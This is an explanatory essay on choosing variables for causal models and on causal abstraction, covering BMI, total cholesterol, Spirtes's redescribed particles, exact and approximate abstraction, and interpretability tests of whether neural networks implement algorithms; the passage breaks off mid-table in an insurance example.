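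This is a good defence of body fat as a cause, but a weaker defence of BMI. Two people could both lower their BMI from 32 to 28, one by losing fat and the other by losing muscle. Correcting for the side effects of exercise or dieting wouldn't make those the same change. BMI combines fat and muscle much as total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, so whether it can serve as a cause of death depends on how much the effects of fat and muscle differ.

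Researchers still use BMI, often with a warning. *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases*, a study of Belgium, assumes that every way of lowering BMI has the same effect on chronic disease, and acknowledges that this is unlikely. *On the estimation of the effect of weight change* tries to reduce the ambiguity by excluding people whose weight changed because they became ill, but it still combines weight loss from diet with weight loss from exercise.

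Limiting the setting can also help a variable serve as a cause. Two habitats may have the same biodiversity but very different interactions between species, so increasing biodiversity may have no single effect on ecosystem stability. Dong suggests that biodiversity can still be a well-defined cause of stability among ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways.

The statistician Paul Holland took the stricter view that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes, which rules out attributes of a person such as obesity or race. Dong considers this too restrictive, since scientists routinely and successfully treat attributes such as mass and chemical composition as causes. But Dong advises against using race as a cause by default, because people disagree about what race is. Changing someone's race could mean changing their genes, their upbringing or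 even their ancestry, and these changes would have different effects. More data on those effects would not settle which change counts as changing race.

### One system, two causal graphs

Spirtes shows in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that the same system can have two complete descriptions with different causal structures, each of which can be translated exactly into the other. This makes it hard to turn "find the real variables and use those", which the cholesterol example might suggest, into a rule for modellers.

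His simplest example has two particles on a line, at positions P1 and P2. The positions are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A particle stays where it is unless something from outside moves it. Moving one doesn't affect the other, so the causal graph has no arrow between P1 and P2.

Spirtes then defines two new variables:

C = 2·P1 + P2  
D = P1 + 2·P2

No information is lost, because anyone who knows C and D can work out the positions:

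P1 = (2C − D) / 3  
P2 = (2D − C) / 3

C and D each have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. Yet neither causes the other. If someone changes one and leaves the other alone, both then stay where they are, as the particles do.

C and D are just another way of describing the same positions at the same moment, so the positions aren't hidden common causes of C and D. The two variables are therefore strongly correlated even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause. This conflicts with the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption in causal inference under which causally unconnected variables are independent. Spirtes keeps a version of the condition by allowing a double-headed arrow between variables that are correlated only because of how someone defined them. But then we can infer even less from a correlation alone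 about what causes what.

The two descriptions also differ in what counts as changing one variable, because an intervention on a single variable in either description changes both variables in the other. If P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6. From the same starting values, setting C to 4 while leaving D at 8 means moving the first particle to 0 and the second to 4.

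Translation can also add arrows. In another of Spirtes's examples, A causes B through the equation B = 3A + E, where E is an outside factor. If C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B, then once the system has settled, its equations are

C = D − E_C  
D = (4/3)·C + (1/3)·E_D

where E_C and E_D are new outside factors that are correlated with each other. One arrow from A to B has become a loop in which C and D each affect the other. Spirtes knew of no algorithm, when he wrote, that could reliably learn graphs with both loops and correlated outside factors. A modeller who starts with C and D may therefore find it much harder to learn the structure from data than one who starts with A and B.

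*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends the result to linear structural equation models in general. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Someone who had grown up with grue and its counterpart "bleen" could define green in terms of them and find green as artificial as we find grue. Similarly, C and D look like artificial combinations of P1 and P2, but P1 and P2 can also be written as combinations of C and D.

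Eberhardt asks whether the ability to intervene can pick out one set of variables. It seems to do so for the particles. A person can push one particle without knowing where the other is, but to change C and leave D alone, they would have to move both at once by exactly coordinated amounts. Spirtes points out that no reliable mechanism could do this instantly for separated particles, because it would need a signal faster than light.

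However, Spirtes does not think this settles the matter for most sciences. The prediction for a change in C is still correct if the change happens by accident, so it doesn't depend on anyone being able to produce the change reliably. Inflation and gross domestic product aren't in separate places like two particles, so it is often unclear what it would mean for an action to affect only one of them. Even with cholesterol, one drug might change only LDL, and another might change the total without changing the difference between LDL and HDL. A modeller who knew only about the second drug could reasonably treat the total and the difference as the basic variables.

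Simplicity does no better as a general rule. It favours A and B over C and D in the example with the loop, since one arrow is simpler than two arrows and a correlation between outside factors. It also favours P1 and P2 over C and D. But (P1 + P2)/√2 and (P1 − P2)/√2, rescaled versions of the particles' midpoint and the gap between them, also have variance 1, are independent and stay the same unless something changes them. Their graph is exactly as simple as the graph for P1 and P2. Spirtes notes that linear systems with normal distributions always have infinitely many such sets of variables. The alternative is also useful in physics, since physicists often prefer the centre of mass and the separation when two bodies attract each other. If the distributions are not normal, the midpoint and the gap are generally not independent, and simplicity can then favour the original positions.

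Translation becomes riskier when a modeller also drops one of the new variables. Suppose a variable records only whether two coins match. Together with the state of either coin, it describes both coins completely, and changing whether they match means turning over the coin left out of the description. If the model contains only the matching variable, nothing determines which coin to turn over. Spirtes compares this with total cholesterol, and again a randomised experiment would not reveal the ambiguity.

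### Woodward's criteria and a tank of gas

Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are still better than others for causal analysis, and looks for criteria that would help researchers to make them. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven of these. Modellers should choose variables that:

1. have a clear answer to what would happen if someone changed them
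2. have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest
3. someone can, in principle, set independently of the values of the other variables
4. satisfy the causal Markov condition or a similar one
5. have causal relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible
6. have causal relationships that remain stable when background conditions change
7. produce a graph that correctly represents what depends on what.

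These are rules of thumb, and they explain several of the failures above. Total cholesterol has an ambiguous effect on heart disease in the first case, and C and D violate the causal Markov condition. The last criterion is harder to use, because checking it requires already knowing most of what the model is meant to discover.

Independent settability seems the most practical of the criteria, and a gas is a good test of it. For an ideal gas, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. Suppose a sealed cylinder contains gas at 300 kelvin, and someone wants to heat it to 330 kelvin without changing the pressure or the volume. They can't, because the pressure and volume of a fixed amount of gas determine its temperature. Heating the gas raises the pressure by 10% if the volume is fixed, or the volume by 10% if a piston moves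 to keep the pressure constant. They can keep both fixed only by letting out about 9% of the gas, which changes n.

An intervention can override most causal equations. In the light-bulb model, a shining bulb lights the room, but someone could cover the bulb and make the room dark anyway. Nobody can override the gas law in this way. It restricts which combinations of pressure, volume and temperature are possible, much as the definition of total cholesterol restricts its values. Treating the three variables as independent causes therefore produces a model that allows impossible interventions.

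The equipment helps determine which variables to treat as causes. In a rigid tank, it makes sense to treat temperature as a cause of pressure. Under a freely moving piston with a constant weight on top, it makes more sense to treat temperature as a cause of volume. "Heat the gas to 330 kelvin" is an ambiguous intervention unless we know the equipment, since it could raise the pressure by 10% or leave it unchanged.

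Applied strictly, however, the criterion excludes too much. Nobody can set the pressure in a rigid tank while also fixing the temperature, volume and amount of gas, so a model that includes those three variables could not include pressure, even as an effect. But an engineer who wants to know whether a heated tank will burst has to include pressure. A more sensible criterion requires only that the variables someone might set together can be set independently of each other.

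The criterion works well for excluding redundant variables. A model shouldn't treat HDL, LDL and their total as three separate causes, because once HDL is fixed, changing the total means changing LDL. But we can't use it to choose between the two descriptions of the particles, because someone could in principle set either P1 and P2 or C and D to any pair of values.

### Choosing from what is available

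Rice accepts Woodward's criteria for causal explanation but thinks they are too narrow, since scientists also build models for other purposes. Whatever the purpose, modellers are limited by the data, mathematical methods and computing time they have. Rice calls this the "tyranny of availability". He argues that availability is usually the main reason for choosing a variable, and that it should be.

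He therefore proposes five criteria of his own. Modellers should prefer variables that their available techniques require, that have worked on similar problems, that connect easily with models at other scales, that they can compare with existing measurements, and that need little computing time. For example, biologists often use the number of eggs an animal fertilises in place of its evolutionary fitness, because they can count the eggs.

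Rice's main example is a 2011 model of chronic wasting disease in mule deer by Martha Garlick and colleagues. Deer move slowly through areas with food and shelter and quickly through poor habitat, so a model that treated the landscape as uniform would be wrong, but following every small patch of land would take too much computation. Garlick and colleagues used a technique from physics that averages over the small patches while preserving their combined effect on how the deer spread. They used blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres because of the data they had, and ignored differences between seasons and sexes so that they could apply the technique. Simulating one year took 45 hours with the detailed version and 3.85 seconds with the averaged one, and the results were similar.

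Rice contrasts this with the argument of the philosopher Robert Batterman, who relies on a theorem in physics to argue that, for large systems of particles, certain variables between the atomic and visible scales are the natural ones. Rice doubts that ecologists will find a comparable theorem about deer. He concludes that modellers can usually claim only that their variables are the best available.

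Rice's account of how scientists choose variables is believable, and it usefully warns against assuming that a successful model's variables are nature's own categories. But it doesn't settle which variables can serve as causes. Total cholesterol was available before anyone distinguished LDL from HDL, and it would do well on most of Rice's criteria, yet in Spirtes and Scheines's first case an intervention on it could help or harm the patient. Rice himself says that the variables in the deer model need not be possible targets for intervention. Saving 45 hours is a good reason to use the fast model to predict the spread of disease, but a wildlife manager who wanted to build a fence would still need to know whether the fast and detailed models predict the same effect from it.

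Some philosophers think that causal claims should remain relative to a choice of variables. Woodward originally defined causes relative to a set of variables, but later removed this restriction from contributing cause, his most general notion of a cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) argues that he should have kept it. Removing it produces two notions of direct cause that have the same implications, within any given set of variables, for which variables someone could change by manipulating others. This distinction is of little use to a theory meant to help people reason about manipulation.

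Relativity seems harmless for direct causes. A switch may be a direct cause of the light in one model and an indirect cause in another that includes the wiring, yet both models can correctly predict what flipping the switch will do. Relativity is also harmless for the two particles, because anyone who uses C and D can translate "move the first particle to 0" into their own variables and get the right answer. But total cholesterol can't be translated into levels of HDL and LDL, because different combinations give the same total. A doctor who knows just the total can therefore rely on its predicted effect only if the prediction is the same for all of those combinations.

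## When a coarse model agrees exactly with a detailed one

The doctor's requirement applies to coarse models in general. Every detailed way of carrying out an intervention must lead to the result the coarse model predicts. Rubenstein and colleagues turned this requirement into a mathematical definition, which modellers can use to check two models of the same system against each other.

### Two routes to one prediction

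The room with two light bulbs illustrates the definition. Suppose someone only cares how many bulbs are shining and replaces B1 and B2 with their sum, N, which is 0, 1 or 2. In the coarse model, the room is light if N is at least 1 or there is daylight.

The abstraction map, τ, assigns each state of the detailed model a state of the coarse model. In the room, τ counts the bulbs that are on, so "bulb 1 on, bulb 2 off, room light" and "bulb 1 off, bulb 2 on, room light" both become "one bulb on, room light". The probability of a coarse state is the total probability of the detailed states that τ merges into it. N is therefore 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4.

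A second map, written ω, translates interventions. For example, it turns do(B1 = 1, B2 = 0) into do(N = 1).

There are now two ways to predict what an intervention i will do to the coarse variables. One is to intervene in the detailed model and translate the result with τ. The other is to translate the intervention with ω and apply it in the coarse model. The models agree exactly if both routes give the same probabilities for every allowed intervention:

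τ(P[detailed state | do(i)]) = P[coarse state | do(ω(i))]

For either do(B1 = 1, B2 = 0) or do(B1 = 0, B2 = 1), both routes predict that one bulb is on and the room is certainly light. These are the two ways to carry out do(N = 1), and the intervention is unambiguous because they have the same effect on the light.

If someone unscrews bulb 1 and leaves bulb 2 alone, however, N is 0 or 1 with equal probability. No intervention in the coarse model produces this result, since setting N fixes it at a single number and leaving N alone sometimes gives 2. The coarse model agrees exactly with the detailed one only if the modeller rules out interventions on a single bulb. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their examples also depend on which interventions the modeller allows.

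In their terms, the coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed model if some map ω satisfies the equation above for every allowed intervention and meets two more conditions. The first is that every coarse intervention is the translation of at least one detailed intervention. Otherwise the coarse model could include interventions that nobody can carry out.

The second condition is that ω preserves the order of interventions. One intervention comes before another if the second sets every variable that the first sets, to the same values, and possibly others. For example, do(B1 = 0) comes before do(B1 = 0, B2 = 0), because someone can unscrew bulb 1 and then bulb 2. If one detailed intervention comes before another, their translations must be in the same order or identical.

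An example from Rubenstein and colleagues shows why this matters. We can think of it as a room with two lamps, where the first always gives 1 unit of light, the second gives a varying amount, and the coarse model contains only the total. Switching off the second lamp makes the total 1, so ω translates this as do(total = 1). Switching off both lamps makes the total 0, so ω translates this as do(total = 0). All the probabilities match. But in the detailed model, someone who has switched off the second lamp can go on to switch off the first, while in the coarse model do(total = 0) contradicts do(total = 1). Someone planning with the coarse model would wrongly conclude that they had to undo do(total = 1) before applying do(total = 0).

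Without the order condition, ω can translate doing nothing into an intervention. If two quantities always cancel, their sum is always zero, and ω could map the untouched system to "set the sum to zero".

Two common simplifications always pass the test. A modeller can drop a variable that affects nothing else. In a model without loops, a modeller can also drop a variable that no allowed intervention sets. For example, someone who never touches the wiring between a switch and a bulb can leave it out and let the switch determine the bulb directly. If the dropped variable affected several others, the modeller has to treat their outside factors as correlated in the coarse model. A modeller can also simplify a model in several steps, and if each step is exact, the final version will still agree with the original.

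### When an average can stand in for its parts

Scientists often replace many variables with their average. Suppose X1 and X2 are the doses of two fertilisers, and Y1 and Y2 are the extra yields in two fields:

Y1 = X1 + 2·X2  
Y2 = 2·X1 + X2

Adding the equations gives Y1 + Y2 = 3·X1 + 3·X2, so the mean yield is always three times the mean dose. Doses of 1 and 3 give yields of 7 and 5, and doses of 2 and 2 give yields of 6 and 6. The mean dose is 2 and the mean yield is 6 in both cases.

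Now suppose the second field responds differently:

Y1 = X1 + 2·X2  
Y2 = 2·X1 + 4·X2

| Doses | Mean dose | Yields | Mean yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 7 and 14 | 10.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 6 and 12 | 9 |

Setting the mean dose to 2 no longer has a single effect on the mean yield. Averaging the doses is now a lossy abstraction, meaning it merges detailed states that have different effects, as total cholesterol did. The model might still be close enough for some purposes, but judging that requires a way to measure the error.

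The two cases differ in the total effect of each fertiliser. In the first case, one more unit of either fertiliser adds 3 to the combined yield. In the second case, one more unit of the first fertiliser adds 3, but one more unit of the second adds 6. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging is exact for any number of inputs and outputs in a linear model of this kind if every input has the same total effect, a, on the outputs, even if the inputs affect individual outputs differently.

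With n inputs and m outputs, the coarse equation is

mean Y = (a·n/m) · mean X + mean of the outside factors

Rubenstein and colleagues give the slope as a/m, which would be 1.5 for the first pair of fields. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the correct slope, a·n/m, which is 3 for the same pair.

The theorem covers setting all the inputs together or all the outputs together, but not one input alone. Setting only X1 leaves the mean dose dependent on X2, so it doesn't set the mean to any particular value. The theorem also covers only the mean yield. Even in the first case, the first field yields 7 when the doses are 1 and 3 but only 6 when they are 2 and 2. The mean dose is 2 both times, so a farmer who owns just that field can't predict its yield from the mean dose.

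### When exact agreement is too easy

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive, because two unrelated models can qualify as versions of each other. For example, one model might describe a forest fire and another a bank account. In each, the outside factors have only one possible combination of values, under which the forest burns and the account contains £100. Neither model allows any intervention. If τ maps every state of the forest model to "the account contains £100", the two routes agree, because there is only one outcome to predict. A similar map works in the other direction, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

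The trick depends on choosing convenient probabilities, so Beckers and Halpern define a uniform transformation, which requires that agreement be possible for every probability distribution over the detailed model's outside factors. If the forest might not burn, the map from the bank account to the forest fails because it produces only one of the possible results.

The definition of a uniform transformation is still not strict enough. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, which we can think of as a switch and a lamp, the first model has the switch control the lamp and allows people to set only the switch. In the second, the switch and the lamp don't affect each other, and people can only set both at once, to matching positions. Every allowed intervention in either model puts the switch and the lamp in the same chosen position, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other,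 even though only the first contains a causal link. Beckers and Halpern accept that this doesn't matter to someone who only cares about the allowed interventions, but they don't think either model is a higher-level description of the other.

The problem arises because τ and ω can be chosen separately. In the switch example, τ leaves every state unchanged, but ω turns "set the switch" into "set the switch and the lamp". Beckers and Halpern prevent this by having τ determine ω. Fixing some detailed variables leaves a set of detailed states possible, and τ maps these to a set of coarse states. If some coarse intervention leaves exactly that set possible, the detailed intervention translates to it. Otherwise the detailed intervention has no translation. Turning bulb 1 on and bulb 2 off leaves only states with one bulb on, so it translates to do(N = 1). Unscrewing bulb 1 alone leaves both N =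 0 and N = 1 possible but not N = 2, so it has no translation.

Their definitions become stricter step by step, and each keeps the requirements of the ones before it:

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Both routes agree for every allowed intervention |
| Uniform transformation | Agreement is possible for every distribution of the outside factors |
| Abstraction | τ determines how interventions translate, and every coarse state has a detailed counterpart |
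| Strong abstraction | The modeller can set any combination of coarse variables to any values |
| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of detailed variables |

An abstraction can fail to be strong because its variables overlap. Beckers and Halpern imagine a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and a coarse model that counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black too, so nobody can set the two counts independently. Woodward's criterion of independent settability is meant to prevent this problem. Using one count for both areas together avoids the problem.

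Some useful coarse variables also fail the stricter tests for a different reason. An object's velocity v, height h and mass m determine its kinetic energy, mv²/2, and its potential energy, 9.81·m·h. A coarse model with only the two energies can represent an intervention that sets velocity, height and mass together, but not one that sets mass alone, because the resulting energies also depend on the object's velocity and height. If the modeller excludes interventions on mass alone, the coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one, but not a strong abstraction.

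Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice. It covers all the applications that Rubenstein and colleagues discuss, including averaging. But Beckers and Halpern think some applications will need the weaker notions, as the energies example does.

### What 99 voters lose in exact agreement

Even a coarse model that passes all these tests can't be used to answer every question that the detailed one can. Beckers and Halpern describe an election in which 99 people vote for or against a proposition, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each advertisement, each person's vote and the total number of votes in favour. The coarse model keeps the advertisements but divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only each group's number of votes in favour and which side won.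 The individual votes can combine in 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) ways, but the group totals can combine in only 34^3 = 39,304.

When someone intervenes on the advertisements, the coarse model gives exactly the same probabilities for each group total and each side's victory as the detailed model of all 99 votes.

However, the coarse model can't predict how any one person will vote. If 20 people in a group of 33 vote in favour, there are about 573 million possible combinations of who those 20 are. The model also can't represent a canvasser persuading voter 3 to vote in favour. The group total could still be anything from 1 to 33 after that intervention, so it doesn't correspond to setting the total to a particular number.

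Suppose an advertisement wins over five people in a group and puts off five others. The group total is the same as if the advertisement had changed nobody's mind, so the coarse prediction is still exactly right. The coarse model is enough for a campaign manager who only wants to know the result, but sending a different leaflet to the five people who were put off requires the detailed one.

### When the map does all the work

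In these examples, the modeller first chooses a simple abstraction map, such as a sum or an average, and then checks whether the models agree. Researchers can also start with a coarse model they suspect is right and search for a map that makes it agree with the system. But a complicated enough map might make almost any coarse model agree.

This is an old worry in the philosophy of computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a loose mapping between physical and computational states is enough, it becomes trivial to claim that an object carries out a computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) instead propose a causal requirement, under which a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after the system is redescribed in new variables without losing information.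 Replacing two particles' positions with C and D was a redescription of this kind.

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through successive layers of simple units. Such networks are a convenient test because researchers can read or change the value of any unit. Geiger and colleagues discuss networks that take two pairs of objects and answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. For example, the answer should be yes for two circles followed by two stars, and no for two circles followed by a star and a square.

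A natural algorithm for this has three steps:

1. Check whether the first two objects are the same.
2. Check whether the last two are the same.
3. Check whether the two results agree.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on one input and replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Suppose the first input is two circles, a star and a square, and they replace the part that stands for step 2 with its value from a run whose input ended in two moons. The same replacement in the algorithm changes its answer from no to yes, because both pairs now count as matching. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change too.

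In one trained network, researchers could not find a separate group of units for each step, because such networks usually spread information across many units. They did find the steps after rotating the network's internal variables, that is, replacing the units' values with certain weighted sums of them. This redescription is modest, but it raises the question of which redescriptions to allow.

Suppose that in a small circuit, D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2. Nothing in this circuit compares the last pair separately. But we can define a new variable that is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. This variable always shows whether the last pair matches, and with it the circuit translates exactly into the three-step algorithm. To set the result of step 1 to "different", however, we would have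 to fix D1 at 0 and rewire D2 to report whether the last two objects differ. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to say that this circuit implements the algorithm, given how unnatural the interventions are.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limits on redescription the test becomes trivial. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

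1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with sentences.
2. Different inputs always produce different values in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the units that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network already solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

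There is then always a map under which the network passes the test for that algorithm. Roughly, the second assumption lets a complicated map recover the original input from any layer, so the map can depend on what the algorithm would do with that input. The third assumption ensures that the map can insert values that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. The test then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

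The theorem shows that if a network solves a task, we can't use an unrestricted test to determine which of the possible algorithms it uses. "Any network implements any algorithm" is slightly too strong as a summary, because the fifth assumption rules out networks that get the answers wrong.

The experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia family of language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They tried to match the models to an algorithm that has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With complex maps, even untrained models with random settings matched the algorithm perfectly. An untrained model is very unlikely to use an algorithm for tracking names, so the map must have learned the task itself.

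On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex maps scored over 80% with an untrained network, but all the maps scored only about 50% for a rival algorithm that first copies one of the objects. A perfect map can exist and still be hard to find, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the low scores to a map that was too small.

### Which maps to allow

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, which replace the units' values with weighted sums of those values. In the tests on names, linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, which seems much more sensible. But the restriction is justified only if networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences non-linearly, though as of 2025 they knew of no large pretrained language model that had been shown to store a causal variable this way.

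One could also weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and prefer a simple map that scores well to a complicated one that scores slightly better. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had a similar debate about earlier tools for reading information from networks and never agreed on how to make this trade-off.

A third is to require maps to work in situations unlike the ones used to find them. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, the scores were low. This seems a better safeguard than measuring how complicated a map is, because it can expose a map that has memorised its examples and doesn't assume anything about how the network stores information.

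*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that linear maps can also mislead. A language model correctly chooses "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". It is then given an extra unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but affects nothing else, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a linear map can link this unit to whatever controls singular and plural verbs, so that substituting a value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes the verb from "is" to "are". The model then passes the test for an absurd rule under which men take singular verbs and women take plural ones.

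They found a map that did this in a real language model without adding any units. They also proved that invertible linear maps can always produce such false matches under certain conditions, and that rotations can under stricter ones.

A more plausible algorithm can mislead in the same way. In Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, Sutter and colleagues found an apparent "carry" variable. When they took its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, and substituted it into 27 + 64, which needs one, the answer tended to change from 91 to 81, as it would if the model used the schoolbook method. But when they removed the part of the model's internal state that contained this variable, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the variable to add, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate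 for a missing part.

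## Measuring what a lossy causal model gets wrong

Most coarse models in use would fail a test for exact agreement. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong about every real gas, but engineers still use it because the errors are usually too small to matter. To know whether a coarse model is good enough, we have to measure its errors.

The abstraction error under an intervention is the distance between the coarse model's prediction and the detailed model's result, after the abstraction map has translated that result into coarse terms. To get one number for a whole model, the modeller has to decide how to measure distance, which interventions to include, and whether to report the worst error or an average.

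### One model with several errors

The two fertilised fields are a good example of how much these decisions matter. When the second field responds more strongly, the mean yield is 1.5·X1 + 3·X2, where X1 and X2 are the doses of the two fertilisers. Suppose a coarse model predicts that the mean yield is 4.5 times the mean dose, which is right when the doses are equal. For a mean dose of 2, it predicts a mean yield of 9. There are five ways to reach that mean dose with whole numbers:

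| Doses | Actual mean yield | Predicted mean yield | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 7.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 10.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 0 and 4 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The worst-case error is 3. If the farmer is equally likely to use each combination, the average error is 1.8. A farmer who can cope with small errors might care more about the probability of an error of at least 2, which is 2/5. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines versions of all three measures.

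The last two measures depend on how often the farmer uses each combination of doses. If the farmer uses equal doses 90% of the time and each of the other combinations 2.5% of the time, the average error falls to 0.225 and the probability of an error of at least 2 falls to 5%. The worst-case error is still 3.

A better coarse equation would not lower the worst-case error. Setting the mean dose to 2 can produce any of the yields from 6 to 12 in the table, so any single prediction is at least 3 away from one of them. In general, the worst-case error of a single prediction is at least half the gap between the highest and lowest results that the coarse model merges. In the first cholesterol case, a medium total could mean a probability of heart disease of 0.1 or 0.8. The worst-case error is therefore at least 0.35 for any prediction, and about 0.51 when the prediction is the observed rate of 0.609.

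Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the modeller, because people care about different things. If a model has several variables, the modeller can give each one a weight:

distance = √(w₁·(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + wₙ·(xₙ − xₙ′)²)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the values in one state, x₁′ to xₙ′ are the values in the other, and the weights w₁ to wₙ express how much each variable matters. A researcher who doesn't care about people's height can give it a weight of zero, so wrong predictions about height add nothing to the error. Two researchers who choose different weights can therefore correctly report different errors for the same pair of models.

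An older way to compare causal models is to count the pairs of variables whose arrows differ between the two graphs. This count is a poor guide to how much the models' predictions differ, since a missing arrow may stand for a tiny effect or a huge one. Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann proposed instead counting the pairs for which an intervention on one variable has different effects on the other in the two models. Beckers and colleagues consider that an improvement but object that it still ignores the size of the difference. It also covers only interventions on single variables, so it misses differences that appear only when someone sets two variables together. And it requires both models to have the same variables, which a coarse model and a detailed one usually don't.

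### Wind, sea temperature and El Niño

The main example in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* is a climate model that Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues learned from data in 2016. The detailed variables are a map of wind speeds and a map of sea surface temperatures across a grid of places in the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues assumed that wind affects temperature and allowed for unmeasured factors that affect both.

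They then looked for a coarse model that sorts the wind maps into a much smaller number of categories and does the same for the temperature maps. They wanted the wind category to have a definite effect on the temperature category, whichever wind map in that category someone chose. One of the temperature categories they found matched El Niño, which climate scientists usually define by how far the average temperature in a rectangular part of the Pacific departs from normal. The coarse model was informative, but its predictions were only approximately right.

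There are two ways to predict the temperature category that follows from a particular wind map. We can use the detailed model to calculate the whole temperature map and then look up its category, or we can look up the category of the wind map and use the coarse model. Beckers and colleagues define the error of the coarse model as the largest distance between the two answers:

error = min over τ_U of max over i and u of d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

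In this formula, i is a detailed intervention, such as setting the wind map, and u is a setting of the outside factors. M_L(u, i) is the state the detailed model produces given u and i, and M_H is the coarse model. As before, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. τ_U translates the outside factors, and the modeller can choose whichever version gives the smallest error. The distance d compares two coarse states.

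If the error is at most α, the coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction of the detailed one. When α = 0, this is the exact abstraction that Beckers and Halpern defined earlier.

Judging a model by its worst-case error can be too strict. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Someone could in principle reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A coarse model that contains only the average temperature would make very poor predictions about that room, but a heater with a fan will most likely spread the warmth fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the modeller assign a probability to each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. The modeller then averages the error over those ways and over the outside factors, and takes the worst case only over the coarse interventions.

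This makes sense for the room because we know how heaters work. It is harder for the Pacific, because nobody can set its winds. A worst case over all conceivable wind maps would include maps with gales and dead calm at alternating grid points, which never happens. An average over the maps that weather stations have recorded would leave out such maps, but it might also leave out the winds of a warmer climate, which someone might want to ask about.

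Errors can also grow when a modeller simplifies in several steps. If they first build an exact coarse model and then replace its equations with simpler ones that are wrong by at most α, the total error is at most α. If they simplify the detailed model first, with an error of at most α, and then abstract from it, the total error is at most k·α. Here k is the most by which the abstraction map magnifies a difference between the results of the original and simplified detailed models. A small error can therefore become a large one. For example, an error of a tenth of a degree in a temperature map might move it across the boundary between "normal" and "El Niño".

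### Lost information and wrong predictions

A model can have abstraction error without information loss, and vice versa. Information loss is how much the coarse state leaves unknown about the detailed one.

In the election with 99 voters, the coarse model loses information, but its predictions about the group totals are still exactly right. If 20 people in a group of 33 voted in favour, and all of the roughly 573 million possible sets of 20 voters are equally likely, the model has lost about 29 bits of information about who they were.

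A causal model can also preserve all the information about a system's state and still make wrong predictions. Suppose someone keeps every variable in the room with two light bulbs but mistakenly writes L = AND(B1, B2, E3), so that the room is light only if both bulbs shine and there is daylight. This model predicts that turning on one bulb at night will leave the room dark.

In 2023, Fabio Zennaro, Paolo Turrini and Theodoros Damoulas proposed separate measures for information loss and abstraction error. Information loss depends on the abstraction map and on how likely the detailed states are. Abstraction error also depends on the coarse model's equations and the interventions. Information loss is the relevant measure for storing or reconstructing data, and abstraction error is the relevant one for choosing an action.

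### Two cheap insurance plans

Merging values causes errors if the values have different effects. The requirement that rules this out is called the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025). Under this condition, two values that the abstraction map merges must lead to the same coarse results in the variables they influence, whatever the outside factors are. Most definitions of abstraction assume this, but modellers can rarely check it because doing so requires the detailed model. Standard methods for compressing data don't account for it.

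Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. The probability that a claim succeeds depends only on the plan:

| Plan | Price | Probability that a claim succeeds | Share of customers at company 1 | Share of customers at company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
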